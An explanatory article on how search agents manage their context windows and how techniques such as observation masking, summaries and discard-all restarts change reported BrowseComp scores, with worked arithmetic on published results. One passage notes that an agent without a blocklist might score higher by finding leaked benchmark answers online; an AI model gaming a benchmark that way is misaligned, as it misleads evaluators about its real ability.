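# Agent benchmark scores with and without context management: are self-reported gains comparable?

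## How agents fill their context window, and the techniques for managing it

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives one model scores of 51.4% and 67.6% on the same benchmark of difficult web-search questions. The difference comes from the software around the model, which for the higher score cleared the agent's history whenever it grew too long.

### The agent loop and its limit

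A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. In each round (papers also write "turn" or "step"), the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a search query or a request to open a web page. Software outside the model executes the call and appends the result to a running record. The model then rereads the whole record, starting with the original question, and writes its next reasoning and call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

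The scaffold is all the software around the model during such a run: the prompts, the tools, the handling of the history and the rules for stopping. Many papers call it the "harness". It has a large influence because the model keeps nothing between rounds except what the scaffold sends back to it. An agent that found a useful page in round 3 can use it in round 30 only if the page, or some trace of it, is still in the history.

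The record cannot outgrow the model's context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can read at one step. DeepSeek-V3.2's limit is 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and search agents reach it quickly. The web documents that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected for *BrowseComp-Plus* average about 5,200 words, or very roughly 7,000 tokens, so fewer than twenty full documents would fill the window. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that tool results made up over 85% of a search agent's history at the end of a run, with the model's reasoning and tool calls making up the rest.

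In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 in a simple scaffold whose only tool returned the full contents of the top ten search results. The agent had a budget of ten calls per question but made 2.8 on average. It scored 7.0%, compared with 17.0% for the same model without tools. Agents in this scaffold mostly failed by running out of space in the context window, after which they had to answer without further searching.

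These percentages are single-attempt scores, or Pass@1. The agent runs once on each question, and the score is the share of questions for which its final answer is correct. A run that uses up its window or budget without an answer normally counts as wrong. Because the answers are free text, evaluators use a second language model, called a judge model, to compare them with the reference answers. The choice of judge can change the score. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, who built GLM-5, report in *GLM-5* (2026) that results on web-search questions varied with both the judge model and the wording of its instructions. They chose OpenAI's official prompt with o3-mini as judge because that pairing agreed best with human marking.

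### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Most of the evidence on context management comes from BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography. Human writers composed them to have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. One question, which appears in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), asks for a 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than thirty years in law enforcement. A proposed title can be checked in minutes, but there is no obvious query for finding the right one. An agent therefore builds up a long history as it tries candidates, looks each of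 them up and abandons most of them.

Full runs are expensive, so researchers often test on a sample of questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* used 120, Yen and colleagues used 300, and *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) used 200.

BrowseComp agents search the live web, which changes daily, usually through a commercial search service that outsiders cannot inspect. The benchmark's age is now also a problem, because papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose its questions and answers (Yang et al., 2026, *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*).

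BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents. Chen and colleagues first had o3 search for pages that support each clue in each question, and they could retrieve a complete set for 1,005 of the 1,266 questions. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages covered every clue and were enough to answer the whole question, and 830 questions passed. To supply distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The collection contains 100,195 documents, with an average of six pages of evidence and 76 distractors per question.

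In the standard setup, the search tool returns five documents per query and cuts each to its first 512 tokens, so one search adds about 2,500 tokens to the history. Almost all the difficulty is in the searching. gpt-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when Chen and colleagues put the evidence documents straight into the prompt, but 14.6% when it had to find them with a keyword search tool.

Yang and colleagues consider the BrowseComp-Plus collection small next to what search agents normally face, and they built their own alternative from 232 BrowseComp questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia alone. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They enlarged their collection to 9.8 million documents and found no reason to change their conclusions, but they tested only two agents, which scored about 10% at best, so the check is weaker evidence than it seems. *CORE* (2026)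 includes among its tests a later variant that pairs BrowseComp-Plus questions with a general web corpus of 553 million documents. Whatever its size, the fixed collection is useful for studying context management because two runs that differ only in how the scaffold handles the history use the same documents and the same search tool.

### What each technique leaves in the context

Context management is any rule that removes, shortens or replaces part of the agent's history during a run so that the run can continue. The techniques are easiest to compare on a single example, and the one below uses invented numbers.

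The window holds 128,000 tokens. The instructions, tool descriptions and question take 1,200. In each round, the model writes 600 tokens of reasoning and tool call, and the tool returns 4,000. After 22 rounds, the context contains 102,400 tokens, or 80% of the window, and 86% of those tokens are tool results. If the scaffold does nothing to shrink the context, five more rounds fit. The 28th round overflows the window, and the run ends without an answer.

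Suppose instead that the scaffold intervenes when the context window is 80% full, the threshold DeepSeek used. The table shows the history immediately afterwards. "Question" includes the instructions and tool descriptions. A placeholder takes 20 tokens and a summary takes 2,000.

| Technique | What the context still holds | Tokens | Further rounds until the history is back at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
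| Observation masking, last 5 results kept | Question, reasoning and tool calls of all 22 rounds, last 5 results | about 34,700 | 15 |
| Keep-recent-5, whole rounds | Question, last 5 rounds | 24,200 | 17 |
| Summary | Question, summary | 3,200 | 22 |
| Partial discard (75%) | Question, last 6 rounds | 28,800 | 16 |
| Discard-all | Question | 1,200 | 22 |

Observation masking, the mildest of these techniques, replaces old tool results ("observations") with a short placeholder and keeps everything the model wrote. In the example, the agent loses the text of its first 17 results but keeps the queries that produced them and any conclusions the model wrote down at the time. A fact that the model read in round 4 but did not write down is no longer in the context.

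Zhang and colleagues add two refinements. They keep error messages from tools visible, because an agent that cannot see why a call failed tends to repeat the mistake. When they masked the errors too, a small model's attempts to open a page failed 22.6% of the time, up from 18.6%. Their scaffold also numbers every page and stores it outside the context, so the agent can reopen it without searching again.

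The name "keep-recent-k" covers two different rules. *GLM-5* sets k = 5 and replaces tool results older than the last five rounds with the sentence "Tool result is omitted to save tokens", but keeps the reasoning and tool calls. Mechanically, this is observation masking. Feng and colleagues test a version called Keep-Last-N, also with a value of five, which deletes the older rounds entirely. As the first two rows of the table show, an agent in round 23 still has a record of every query it has tried under the GLM-5 rule, but under Keep-Last-N it has a record of only five, and nothing in its context would stop it from repeating the query from round 2.

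An agent can also mask in every round instead of waiting for a threshold. Zhang and colleagues do this, and the GLM-5 rule does it once a run has more than five rounds. The GLM-5 developers got the same results with other values of k and with a trigger based on tokens. In the invented run, masking continuously slows the growth of the history from 4,600 tokens a round to 620. The model's own writing still accumulates, and after about 130 rounds the history again fills 80% of the window, with little left to mask.

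Summarization, which many developers call compaction, replaces the history with a short text written by a model. The agent then continues from the question and that text. What the summary keeps depends on which model writes it, and this varies between systems. Meituan's LongCat model writes its own summary once the history passes 80,000 tokens. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that training the model specifically for this, on 15,000 examples, improved accuracy by about 3%. Feng and colleagues used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write the summaries for every agent they tested. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, use GPT-5-mini. When a second model writes the summaries, the agent's score with context management depends partly on that model.

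The summary in *QUEST* has a fixed format that separates claims the agent has checked against a source, claims that another source contradicts, and claims that are still uncertain. Each uncertain claim comes with a page to visit or a query to run again. Most systems use ordinary prose instead. Yen and colleagues summarise the whole history after a set number of rounds rather than at a token threshold. In all of these approaches, a mistake in the summary is hard to correct because the pages that would expose it are no longer in the context.

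Partial discard deletes the oldest part of the history without replacing it. DeepSeek's version removes the first 75% of the tool-call history. If it also removes the reasoning attached to those calls, the agent in the example keeps its last six rounds, nearly the same as with whole-round keep-recent. The results differ more when rounds vary in length, because partial discard keeps a fixed share of the history while keep-recent keeps a fixed number of rounds.

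Discard-all removes the entire history and returns the agent to the original question, with no findings, no list of dead ends and no sign that it has already worked for 22 rounds. The agent may well repeat its first query, but it won't necessarily follow the same path afterwards, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and a live search service can return different pages. The scaffold still counts rounds across restarts. Feng and colleagues allow 400 rounds per question, and a run that reaches this turn budget without an answer fails. At 22 rounds per segment, the budget allows 18 full segments, each starting from the original question.

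Developers also combine techniques. The GLM-5 scaffold masks old tool results throughout and, when the history still passes a second threshold, discards everything and restarts. A parameter search set that threshold at 32,000 tokens, far below the size of the window. In the invented run, discard-all alone would trigger at that threshold in round 7. With masking as well, the history does not reach the threshold until round 18, so each segment lasts more than twice as long. Meituan's LongCat agent instead summarises whenever the history passes 80,000 tokens, and resets to the question only when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

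The scaffold controls when to apply each of the techniques described so far, but it can also let the model decide by offering context management as a tool. *DeepSeek-V3.2* likens discard-all to a "new context tool" that Anthropic describes in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5. With such a tool, the model in the invented run might clear its context in round 9, after concluding that a line of search is hopeless, or wait until the window is nearly full. The agent then reads the question and any notes the tool lets the model keep. The benchmark therefore partly tests the model's choice of when to clear, whereas with a fixed threshold the scaffold sets the timing. The numbered page store in Zhang and colleagues' scaffold gives the model less control, letting it choose what to bring back into the context but not what to remove, which the scaffold decides.

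### Where context management ends

Several other practices help agents with long tasks, and some are hard to distinguish from context management in a table of results.

Discard-all most closely resembles retrying. Feng and colleagues describe a run under it as a series of "reset-based attempts", which is fair, because a run that is about to overflow is about to fail. But an ordinary retry follows a finished attempt that a test suite or a person, for example, has judged inadequate. Discard-all restarts the agent based on context length alone, before it has answered and without checking anything against the reference answer. If the agent commits to a wrong answer in its first segment, it doesn't get a second segment. This is why developers can report the result as Pass@1. Pass@k credits the agent if any of k answers is right, so it requires the answer key to select the right one. Still, "single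 attempt" is a stretch for a run that may start from the bare question 18 times.

A verification step changes when the agent stops. In DeepSeek's version for olympiad mathematics, the model wrote a proof, graded it and revised it until it gave the proof a perfect grade or reached a cap on revisions. Such a loop doesn't require deleting any history, so an agent can use it with or without context management. The two overlap in *QUEST*, whose summaries direct the agent to the claims it should check next.

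Agents can also make several attempts in parallel. As a comparison for its context-management results, DeepSeek ran the agent several times independently on each question and kept the run with the fewest steps. Each run had its own full context window, and none continued past the end of it. Meituan's "Heavy Thinking" mode likewise produces several lines of reasoning in parallel, and a further model call combines them into one decision. Feng and colleagues propose *AgentSwing*, which makes three versions of the history when it reaches the threshold: one keeps only the last rounds, one is a summary, and one keeps only the question. The agent continues from each version for a few rounds, then the model chooses one and the others are dropped. A score from *AgentSwing* therefore reflects both context management, from the deletions, and a small parallel search, from the branching.

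Sub-agents divide the history between them instead of cutting it. In Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, one of the systems that Yen and colleagues examined, a manager agent gives a search agent a sub-task. The search agent fills its own context with pages and returns only a summary, so the manager never reads the raw results. This saves context much as summarizing the history does, but the work is divided from the first round, before there is any history to manage. The approach also has its own failure modes, and in about 10% of runs this system called no tools.

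Summarising each web page as it arrives also keeps the history short. In Search-o1, a model condenses search results before they enter the agent's context. Yen and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which condenses the whole history later. Under the definition above, only their method is context management, because Search-o1 changes what enters the record and leaves the existing record alone. In the invented run, replacing 4,000-token results with 1,000-token page summaries would delay the 80% mark from round 22 to round 64.

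A larger window only delays the point at which the context fills up. Doubling it to 256,000 tokens would give the invented run 55 rounds. Holding all 400 rounds of Feng and colleagues' turn budget without deleting anything would take a window of about 1.84 million tokens, and the model would have to find what it needs in all of that text at every step.

In published results, "with context management" most often covers masking, summaries, discards and their combinations without distinguishing between them, so results from restarting with only the original question and from lightly trimming old pages can appear in the same column. Sub-agents and page-by-page summaries usually count as part of the system's design and are present in runs both with and without context management. For instance, the page-reading tool in Feng and colleagues' experiments extracts only the information relevant to the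 agent's stated goal, even in the runs labeled "w/o CM".

The labels can also be unreliable. The results table in *GLM-5* has one row for BrowseComp and another for BrowseComp with context management. The plain row lists 62.0% for GLM-5, but elsewhere the report gives this as the agent's score with keep-recent switched on, and 55.3% as its score without it. Xie and colleagues list 45.5% and 64.6% for their largest model and mark only the higher figure as a discard-all result. Since their agent has a built-in summariser, the lower figure is probably not an unmanaged score either. DeepSeek also uses "context management" for a rule in ordinary conversation that keeps the model's reasoning through a series of tool calls and deletes it when the user sends a new message. In scaffolds that pass tool results to the model as user messages, each new result can therefore delete the earlier reasoning.

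## What a score without context management measures

In an unmanaged run, the agent's history grows until the agent answers or reaches a limit. The resulting score depends on both the model and its scaffold. *Iris* (2026), a report on two search agents by Ziyuan Liu, Hengqi Liu and colleagues at the AllSpark Team, describes scores without context management as a more direct measurement of the agent, because they depend mainly on the training data and the search behaviour the model has learned. But the developer still decides how much text the model can read, what happens when the space runs out, how many steps the agent may take and what the tools return. Changing any of these can change the score.

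### Window, overflow and turn budget

Evaluators have some choice about the size of the context window. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens that supports 256,000 with YaRN, a method for extending the window. The report also includes a retrieval test at 512,000 tokens, a length the developers do not claim to support. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens, but in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the company caps its search and coding agents at 512,000. In the invented run from the previous section, where each round adds 4,600 tokens, a window of 128,000 tokens holds 27 rounds, one of 512,000 holds 111 and one of a million holds 217.

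Overflow normally counts as a wrong answer, but the scaffold can instead stop the search and make the agent answer from what it has read so far, as happened to o3 in the experiment by Yen and colleagues. These forced answers are often guesses, but some are right. Suppose a quarter of the tasks overflow and the agent guesses correctly on 10% of those. The unmanaged score is then 2.5 points higher than if every overflow counted as wrong, and the gain from context management is 2.5 points smaller. Two teams could therefore correctly report different unmanaged scores for the same model with the same window.

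Overflow may also be rarer than these rules suggest. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models without context management on 100 BrowseComp questions, five times each, with a limit of 100 turns. GLM-4.7, with a window of about 200,000 tokens, scored 33.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B, with 256,000, scored 35.0%. For both models, 0.0% of runs ended without an answer. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs, and Qwen3.5 53.4%, by giving up or by giving a wrong answer that it had marked as uncertain in its reasoning. They stopped early, after an average of 28 and 22 tool calls respectively. Prompting the agents to keep searching, up to twice per run, lowered these shares by only 0.4 points.

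For these two models, the unmanaged score largely reflects how soon the agent stops trying. A more generous overflow rule would not have changed it. The team tested only open models because commercial ones usually hide the reasoning needed for its classification, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

The turn budget matters most when it is tight. With at most ten searches per BrowseComp question, the A.X K2 developers measured 29.1% for GLM-5.1, 21.5% for Kimi-K2.6 and 16.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the same three models at 79.3%, 83.2% and 73.2%. The budget can't account for all of that difference, because DeepSeek ran its own model with discard-all switched on, for up to 500 steps, and the two sets of scores probably also differ in search tools and reasoning effort. The change in ranking is harder to dismiss. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi-K2.6 by 7.6 points with ten searches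 but trails it by 3.9 in DeepSeek's table. A short budget favors models that write good first queries, whereas the ability to recover from bad queries matters more under a long budget.

With a large window, a run can reach its turn limit before it fills the window. At 4,600 tokens a round, the 100-turn cap that Xia and colleagues used would end a run well before it filled a million tokens. At the same rate, a run under the 500-step cap in *DeepSeek-V4* would fill 512,000 tokens before it reached the cap.

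### What the tools return

Yen and colleagues found that a search tool that returns whole documents can fill the context window within three calls. Zhang and colleagues built a search tool that returns 15 short extracts per query, and their agent then opens the pages it selects, 50 lines at a time. Both setups count as having no context management if nothing is removed from the history.

Tools can also affect the score in ways unrelated to length. The Iris team's scaffold blocks the Hugging Face pages that host benchmark questions and answers. It removes them from search results and prevents the model from opening them, even if the model types the address from memory. An agent without this block might score higher because it found the answers.

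A tool that shortens pages before the agent reads them is a harder case. While training the Iris agents, the team had another model (Qwen3.5-397B in the reinforcement learning stage) condense every retrieved page into a short digest relevant to the query. *Iris* describes the digests as the only form of context reduction in these training runs, since nothing pruned the history afterwards. The team kept the tools the same when it evaluated the agents with and without context management, so the "without" runs almost certainly used digests too, although the description of the evaluation does not mention them.

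The label "without context management" is still correct, because summarising pages as they arrive is not context management. But the smaller agent, Iris-mini, has 35 billion parameters, and the summariser used in its training has 397 billion. If the evaluation used the same summariser, Iris-mini's BrowseComp score of 64.7% without context management depends partly on a model about eleven times its size to extract the relevant content from each page.

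Digests of 1,000 tokens would also let the invented run fit 79 rounds into its window instead of 27. An agent that reads raw pages would need context management to reach 79 rounds.

The difference between the two settings in *Iris* is still a fair estimate of the gain, because both use the same tools. Comparisons with other teams' unmanaged scores are less reliable, since those agents may have read the pages in full. Shortening pages before the agent reads them is common enough that a reader can't assume whether another team did it. The page-reading tool that Xia and colleagues used also extracts only the evidence relevant to the agent's goal, which is probably one reason their BrowseComp runs did not overflow the context window.

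### DeepSeek-V3.2's two scores

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports BrowseComp scores of 51.4% without context management and 67.6% with the discard-all strategy. DeepSeek treats the higher score as final and gives the lower one for reference. It managed the context because roughly "20%+" of the test cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token window. A short calculation shows whether that much overflow can explain the 16.2-point gain.

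Until the history reaches the trigger threshold, a managed run and an unmanaged run follow exactly the same rules. Tasks that finish before the threshold therefore contribute the same amount to both scores, apart from chance. Let *p* be the share of tasks that reach the threshold and *a* the accuracy on the tasks that do not. On the tasks that do reach it, let *u* be the accuracy without context management and *m* the accuracy with it. Then:

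unmanaged score = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *u*

managed score = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *m*

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the tasks that finished early:

gain = *p* × (*m* − *u*)

The gain is the share of tasks that reach the threshold, multiplied by the improvement on those tasks.

DeepSeek does not state how it scored the runs that overflowed, and the calculation below is not DeepSeek's. If overflow counted as wrong, so that *u* is zero, and context management affected exactly 20% of the tasks, then all 16.2 points came from that 20%, and the agent solved 81% of those tasks with discard-all on. The entire unmanaged score would have come from the other 80% of tasks, of which the agent would have solved 64%. The agent would therefore have done better on the tasks that overflowed than on the tasks that fitted, even though the overflowing tasks were presumably harder and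 the agent restarted them with an empty history. That is hard to believe, so more than 20% of the tasks must have been affected. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

| Share of tasks affected | Managed accuracy needed on those tasks | Accuracy on all other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 64% |
| 24% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 54% | 73% |
| 40% | 41% | 86% |

If 24% of the tasks are long, the agent is equally accurate on long and short tasks. The share must therefore be at least 24% if long tasks are at least as hard as short ones. A share of 30% is more plausible, with the agent solving about half of the long tasks and three quarters of the short ones, but DeepSeek's figures do not determine the exact share.

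The "+" in DeepSeek's estimate means the share could be 24% or more. The 80% trigger also adds some tasks, because it interrupts runs that would have finished between 102,400 and 128,000 tokens. Some of those runs would have ended in a correct answer, so *u* is not zero for them. Discarding the history may even lose an answer the agent had nearly confirmed.

The 20% figure is even less plausible if DeepSeek forced an answer when the context overflowed instead of counting the task as wrong. If one in ten forced answers were correct, the agent would have had to solve 91% of the affected tasks under discard-all.

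The 51.4% score therefore depends on both how often the agent finished within 128,000 tokens and how often it was right when it did. A wordy model loses points by running out of tokens, even if its search is on the right track. DeepSeek saw this on MCP-Mark, a tool-use benchmark on which it did not manage the context. The model often rechecked its work unnecessarily and ran past the limit, and DeepSeek believes this lowered its score, which was 38.0%.

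### Better scaffolds raise the unmanaged score

In the identity, *u* falls when long runs without context management fail more often, which leaves more for context management to recover. A poor scaffold can cause these failures as easily as a poor model can.

Zhang and colleagues ran their scaffold with masking switched off, so that it removed nothing from the history, and compared its scores with the best published BrowseComp-Plus results for the same models and search tools. Their scores were higher by 11.2 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 12.4 for GPT-OSS-120B and 12.6 for Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model specialised in web research. These differences are about as large as the 11.7 points that masking added in the study's best case.

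Several features of the scaffold may have contributed. The agent can search for an exact phrase within a page it has found, return to any earlier page by number, and take up to 500 turns. Most of the models can also make several tool calls in one turn, but the two GPT-OSS models cannot, so this doesn't explain their improvement. The study does not show how much each feature adds.

Based on this comparison, the team warns that a weak baseline inflates the apparent value of context management. If an agent is already failing because of its scaffold, any method that clears clutter from the context can seem to help. The reasoning is sound, but the study does not test it directly. A direct test would apply the same masking rule in a worse scaffold and check whether the gain was larger. The team's experiments on individual scaffold features measured only how often attempts to open a page failed.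 Even so, a developer who reports a 12-point gain over a basic agent loop has not shown that context management was needed, since better tools alone might have produced the same gain.

### Windows of about a million tokens

A larger window should shrink the gain from context management, because more runs can finish without it. The clearest figures are for Kimi K3, an open model with a million-token window. Its developer, Kimi (2026), reports 91.2% on BrowseComp with a summary triggered at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with the full window and no context management. The 0.8-point gain is about ten questions if Kimi ran all 1,266. The standard error of a single score near 91% is also about 0.8 points, so the true gain could be zero.

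Some of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, since an agent that already scores 90.4% has less than ten points left to gain. But summaries also recovered only about 8% of the questions that K3 missed without them, compared with a third for DeepSeek-V3.2 under discard-all. The 0.8-point gain still affects the ranking in Kimi's comparison table, where K3's managed score puts it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4%. Without context management, K3 would have tied with GPT-5.6 Sol.

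Other models with very large windows provide less evidence. DeepSeek again used discard-all for V4 on BrowseComp, and the results tables in *DeepSeek-V4* list only the managed score, 83.4% for the Pro model at maximum effort, so readers can't tell from them whether raising the limit from 128,000 to 512,000 tokens reduced the gain from context management. DeepSeek may have had reason to keep managing the context despite the extra room, because V4's performance on a retrieval test was stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly beyond that.

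Kimi cites 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and describes its own summary strategy as the one in the Claude model cards. Both scores were therefore probably obtained with context management, and neither is accompanied by a score without it.

Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose window is also a million tokens, with and without masking. Masking raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from 80.5% to 84.3% and made no difference on two of the three live-web benchmarks. This is consistent with large windows leaving little to gain, but small gains can have other causes. GPT-OSS-120B, whose window is only 128,000 tokens, gained just 0.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search tool.

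A moderately larger window doesn't reliably reduce the gain either. According to *Iris*, context management helps less as the available context grows, yet its own agents, with 256,000 tokens, still gained 16.0 and 17.5 points on BrowseComp from discard-all. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 16.2 points with half the window. These are different models in different scaffolds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the window, but it gives no sign that doubling the window reduced the gain.

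The experiment by Xia and colleagues suggests one reason. Summaries triggered at 32,000 tokens added 11.6 points for Qwen3.5 and 15.2 for GLM-4.7, although none of the unmanaged runs had ended for lack of room. The identity still applies, with *p* as the share of runs that pass 32,000 tokens, but *u* is low because the agents gave up or guessed long before the window was full, so a larger window would not have raised it. K3 may gain so little because a million tokens is enough for almost every question, or because it gives up less often. Unmanaged runs of K3 at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens would help distinguish these explanations, but Kimi's announcement includes neither.

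## Why scores rise when context is managed

The gain from context management equals the share of tasks that reach the trigger threshold multiplied by the improvement on those tasks. That improvement can come from up to three changes that occur when a scaffold shortens the history. First, the agent can take more steps before it runs out of room. Second, the model reads a shorter text at each later step, which it may use more reliably. Third, if the scaffold discards the whole history, as discard-all does, the agent also makes a fresh attempt, free of the assumptions that misled it earlier. Masking and summaries provide only the first two changes, because they keep the agent's earlier reasoning, or a digest of it, in the context.

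Feng and colleagues describe two runs turn by turn that illustrate what an agent can gain and lose by starting afresh. In one, GPT-OSS-120B had to find what a sideshow performer had eaten. It located the right document in turn 13, then spent the next eleven turns trying to open it or find another copy. The scaffold discarded the history, and six turns later the agent found the text at a different address and read that the answer was live crickets. In the other, DeepSeek-V3.2 had just come across the right rapper's name when its history reached the threshold. A trial continuation that started with only the question lost that clue and went back to broad searching, while one that kept the last five rounds reached the answer within eight turns.

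### Finish rate and terminal precision

Feng and colleagues split a benchmark score into two factors. The finish rate, which they call "search efficiency", is the share of tasks on which the agent gives a final answer before its resources run out. Terminal precision is the share of those answers that are correct.

score = finish rate × terminal precision

Under discard-all, a task can have several attempts. If each attempt finishes with probability *f*, independently of the others, then all *N* attempts fail to finish with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, and so:

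finish rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

As an invented example, suppose an unmanaged agent finishes 90% of its tasks and gets half of those right, for a score of 45%. With discard-all, each attempt has less room and only 40% of attempts finish, but 70% of the answers are right. A single attempt would score 28%. Four attempts finish 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the tasks and score 61%. The managed agent finishes slightly fewer tasks but scores 16 points more.

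Feng and colleagues found that unmanaged runs typically had the highest finish rate and the lowest terminal precision. Discard-all runs had close to the lowest finish rate and the highest precision, and runs using summaries or Keep-Last-N fell in between. The gain from context management in these experiments therefore did not come from finishing more tasks. DeepSeek's explanation, that context management rescues runs that would otherwise overflow, fits these results poorly, perhaps because the page-reading tool returned only short extracts.

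The experiments covered 200 BrowseComp tasks and three models, each with a 128,000-token window and a budget of 400 turns. The scaffold intervened once the history filled 20% of the window for GPT-OSS-120B and 40% for the other two models. In the table, "hard tasks" are those where the history reached this threshold under every strategy.

| Model | Strategy | Score, all 200 tasks | Hard tasks answered | Hard tasks answered correctly | Average turns on hard tasks |
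|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (122 hard tasks) | None | 39.5% | – | – | – |
| | Discard-all | 50.5% | 51 | 35 | 297 |
| | Summary | 48.0% | 68 | 35 | 248 |
| | Keep-Last-5 | 52.5% | 91 | 43 | 205 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (73 hard tasks) | None | 43.5% | – | – | – |
| | Discard-all | 58.0% | 40 | 24 | 268 |
| | Summary | 48.5% | 72 | 22 | 132 |
| | Keep-Last-5 | 52.0% | 53 | 23 | 184 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch (45 hard tasks) | None | 48.0% | – | – | – |
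| | Discard-all | 58.0% | 11 | 9 | 341 |
| | Summary | 55.0% | 35 | 9 | 216 |
| | Keep-Last-5 | 53.0% | 42 | 9 | 153 |

Every strategy scored higher than the unmanaged runs. AgentSwing, which tries all three strategies and lets the model choose a continuation, scored higher than any of them, at 60.0%, 62.5% and 60.5%. When the scaffold picked the continuation at random, GPT-OSS-120B scored 51.0% and Tongyi-DeepResearch 56.5%, about the same as with the fixed strategies.

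The last three columns make terminal precision look less informative than the framework suggests. On its 45 hard tasks, Tongyi-DeepResearch got nine right under each fixed strategy. It answered 11 tasks under discard-all (82% precision) and 42 under Keep-Last-5 (21%). The benchmark gives no credit for wrong or missing answers, so the two strategies scored the same. Precision was higher under discard-all because the agent gave no answer on tasks that it otherwise got wrong. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 are nearly the same, with 22 to 24 correct answers under every fixed strategy.

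To remove this effect, Feng and colleagues also computed precision only on tasks that finished under every setting they compared. They varied the discard-all threshold while keeping the 400-turn budget fixed. For both models they tested, this aligned precision fell steadily as the context allowed per attempt grew. They attribute the fall to context rot, a decline in a model's performance as its context gets longer.

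The result is good evidence that smaller contexts produce better answers, but it doesn't show that the model processes them better. An attempt that needs 80,000 tokens is often going badly, and a low threshold stops it before it can end in a wrong answer. That would raise precision even if the model processed long contexts perfectly.

Xia and colleagues show how strong such selection can be. They ran agents eight times on each BrowseComp question without context management and kept the answer from the run with the fewest turns. This raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 35.0% for a single run to 54.0%, and GLM-4.7's from 33.8% to 52.7%, because short runs are much more likely to be right, whatever the reason they are short.

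### Restarts are not independent draws

The formula for *N* attempts describes a single task, and Feng and colleagues say that treating the attempts as independent is an approximation. Applying the formula to a whole benchmark also requires assuming that every task is equally easy to finish. Suppose that in the invented example the agent finishes half the tasks in 75% of attempts and the other half in 5%. The average is still 40%, but four attempts now finish 59% of the tasks instead of 87%, and the score is 41%, below the unmanaged 45%.

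Real tasks differ about this much. In the two runs described above, the agent reached the threshold after 23 or 24 turns, so a 400-turn budget allows about 17 attempts. Under discard-all, GPT-OSS-120B finished 42% of its hard tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 finished 55%. If the attempts were independent, those rates would imply a 3% to 5% chance of finishing on each attempt. Each of the other tasks had at least one run that ended before the first trigger.

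Restarts did help the model finish some of the hard tasks. If the unfinished runs used all 400 turns, the hard tasks that finished took 155 to 160 turns on average, or six to seven attempts. But GPT-OSS-120B still had no answer for at least 71 of the 200 tasks when its budget ran out, whereas the formula would have predicted almost none.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that fix software. Its theorem is that clean restarts beat retries with the failed attempt still in the context, provided that the visible failure lowers the chance of success. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the paper gives a 76.1% chance of success on a clean attempt and 11.3% on a retry after a failure. Three clean attempts would then solve 98.6% of the tasks, compared with 81.2% for three attempts that keep the history.

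The theorem is correct, but the 98.6% figure is hard to believe. Tasks that an agent has already failed once are harder on average than the rest, and this alone could explain much of the drop from 76.1% to 11.3%. A clean restart removes the failed attempt from the context but doesn't make the task easier.

*AgentDiscover* (2026) provides better evidence that an old history can hold an agent back. The system proposes and scores candidate solutions to problems such as transaction scheduling. After more than five candidates without progress, clearing the agent's context raised both the chance of beating the best score so far and the size of the improvement. The agent stores its candidates in a database outside the context, so a reset deletes the conversation but keeps the results. With discard-all on BrowseComp, the agent loses its findings too.

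### Steps, tokens and the price of a higher score

Context management also makes runs longer, which uses more test-time compute, the computation spent running a model rather than training it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek compared strategies under different compute budgets. Summaries lengthened the average run to 364 steps and scored 60.2%. Discard-all scored 67.6%, and DeepSeek rated it more efficient than summaries. Parallel attempts scored about as well as discard-all but needed many more steps.

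Part of that saving arises because discard-all starts another attempt only on questions that still have no answer, while a parallel method runs every attempt on every question. In the invented example, the parallel method always runs four attempts per question, while discard-all runs an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216, or about 2.2. DeepSeek concludes that benchmark comparisons have to account for the actual cost of compute.

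The Chinese company StepFun published a similar comparison on 200 BrowseComp questions in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Strategy | Score | Average steps | Points gained per 100 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 86 | – |
| Summary | 57.0% | 131 | 16.7 |
| Keep first and last rounds | 58.0% | 244 | 5.4 |
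| Discard-all | 66.0% | 302 | 7.6 |
| Multi-agent | 68.5% | 721 | 3.0 |

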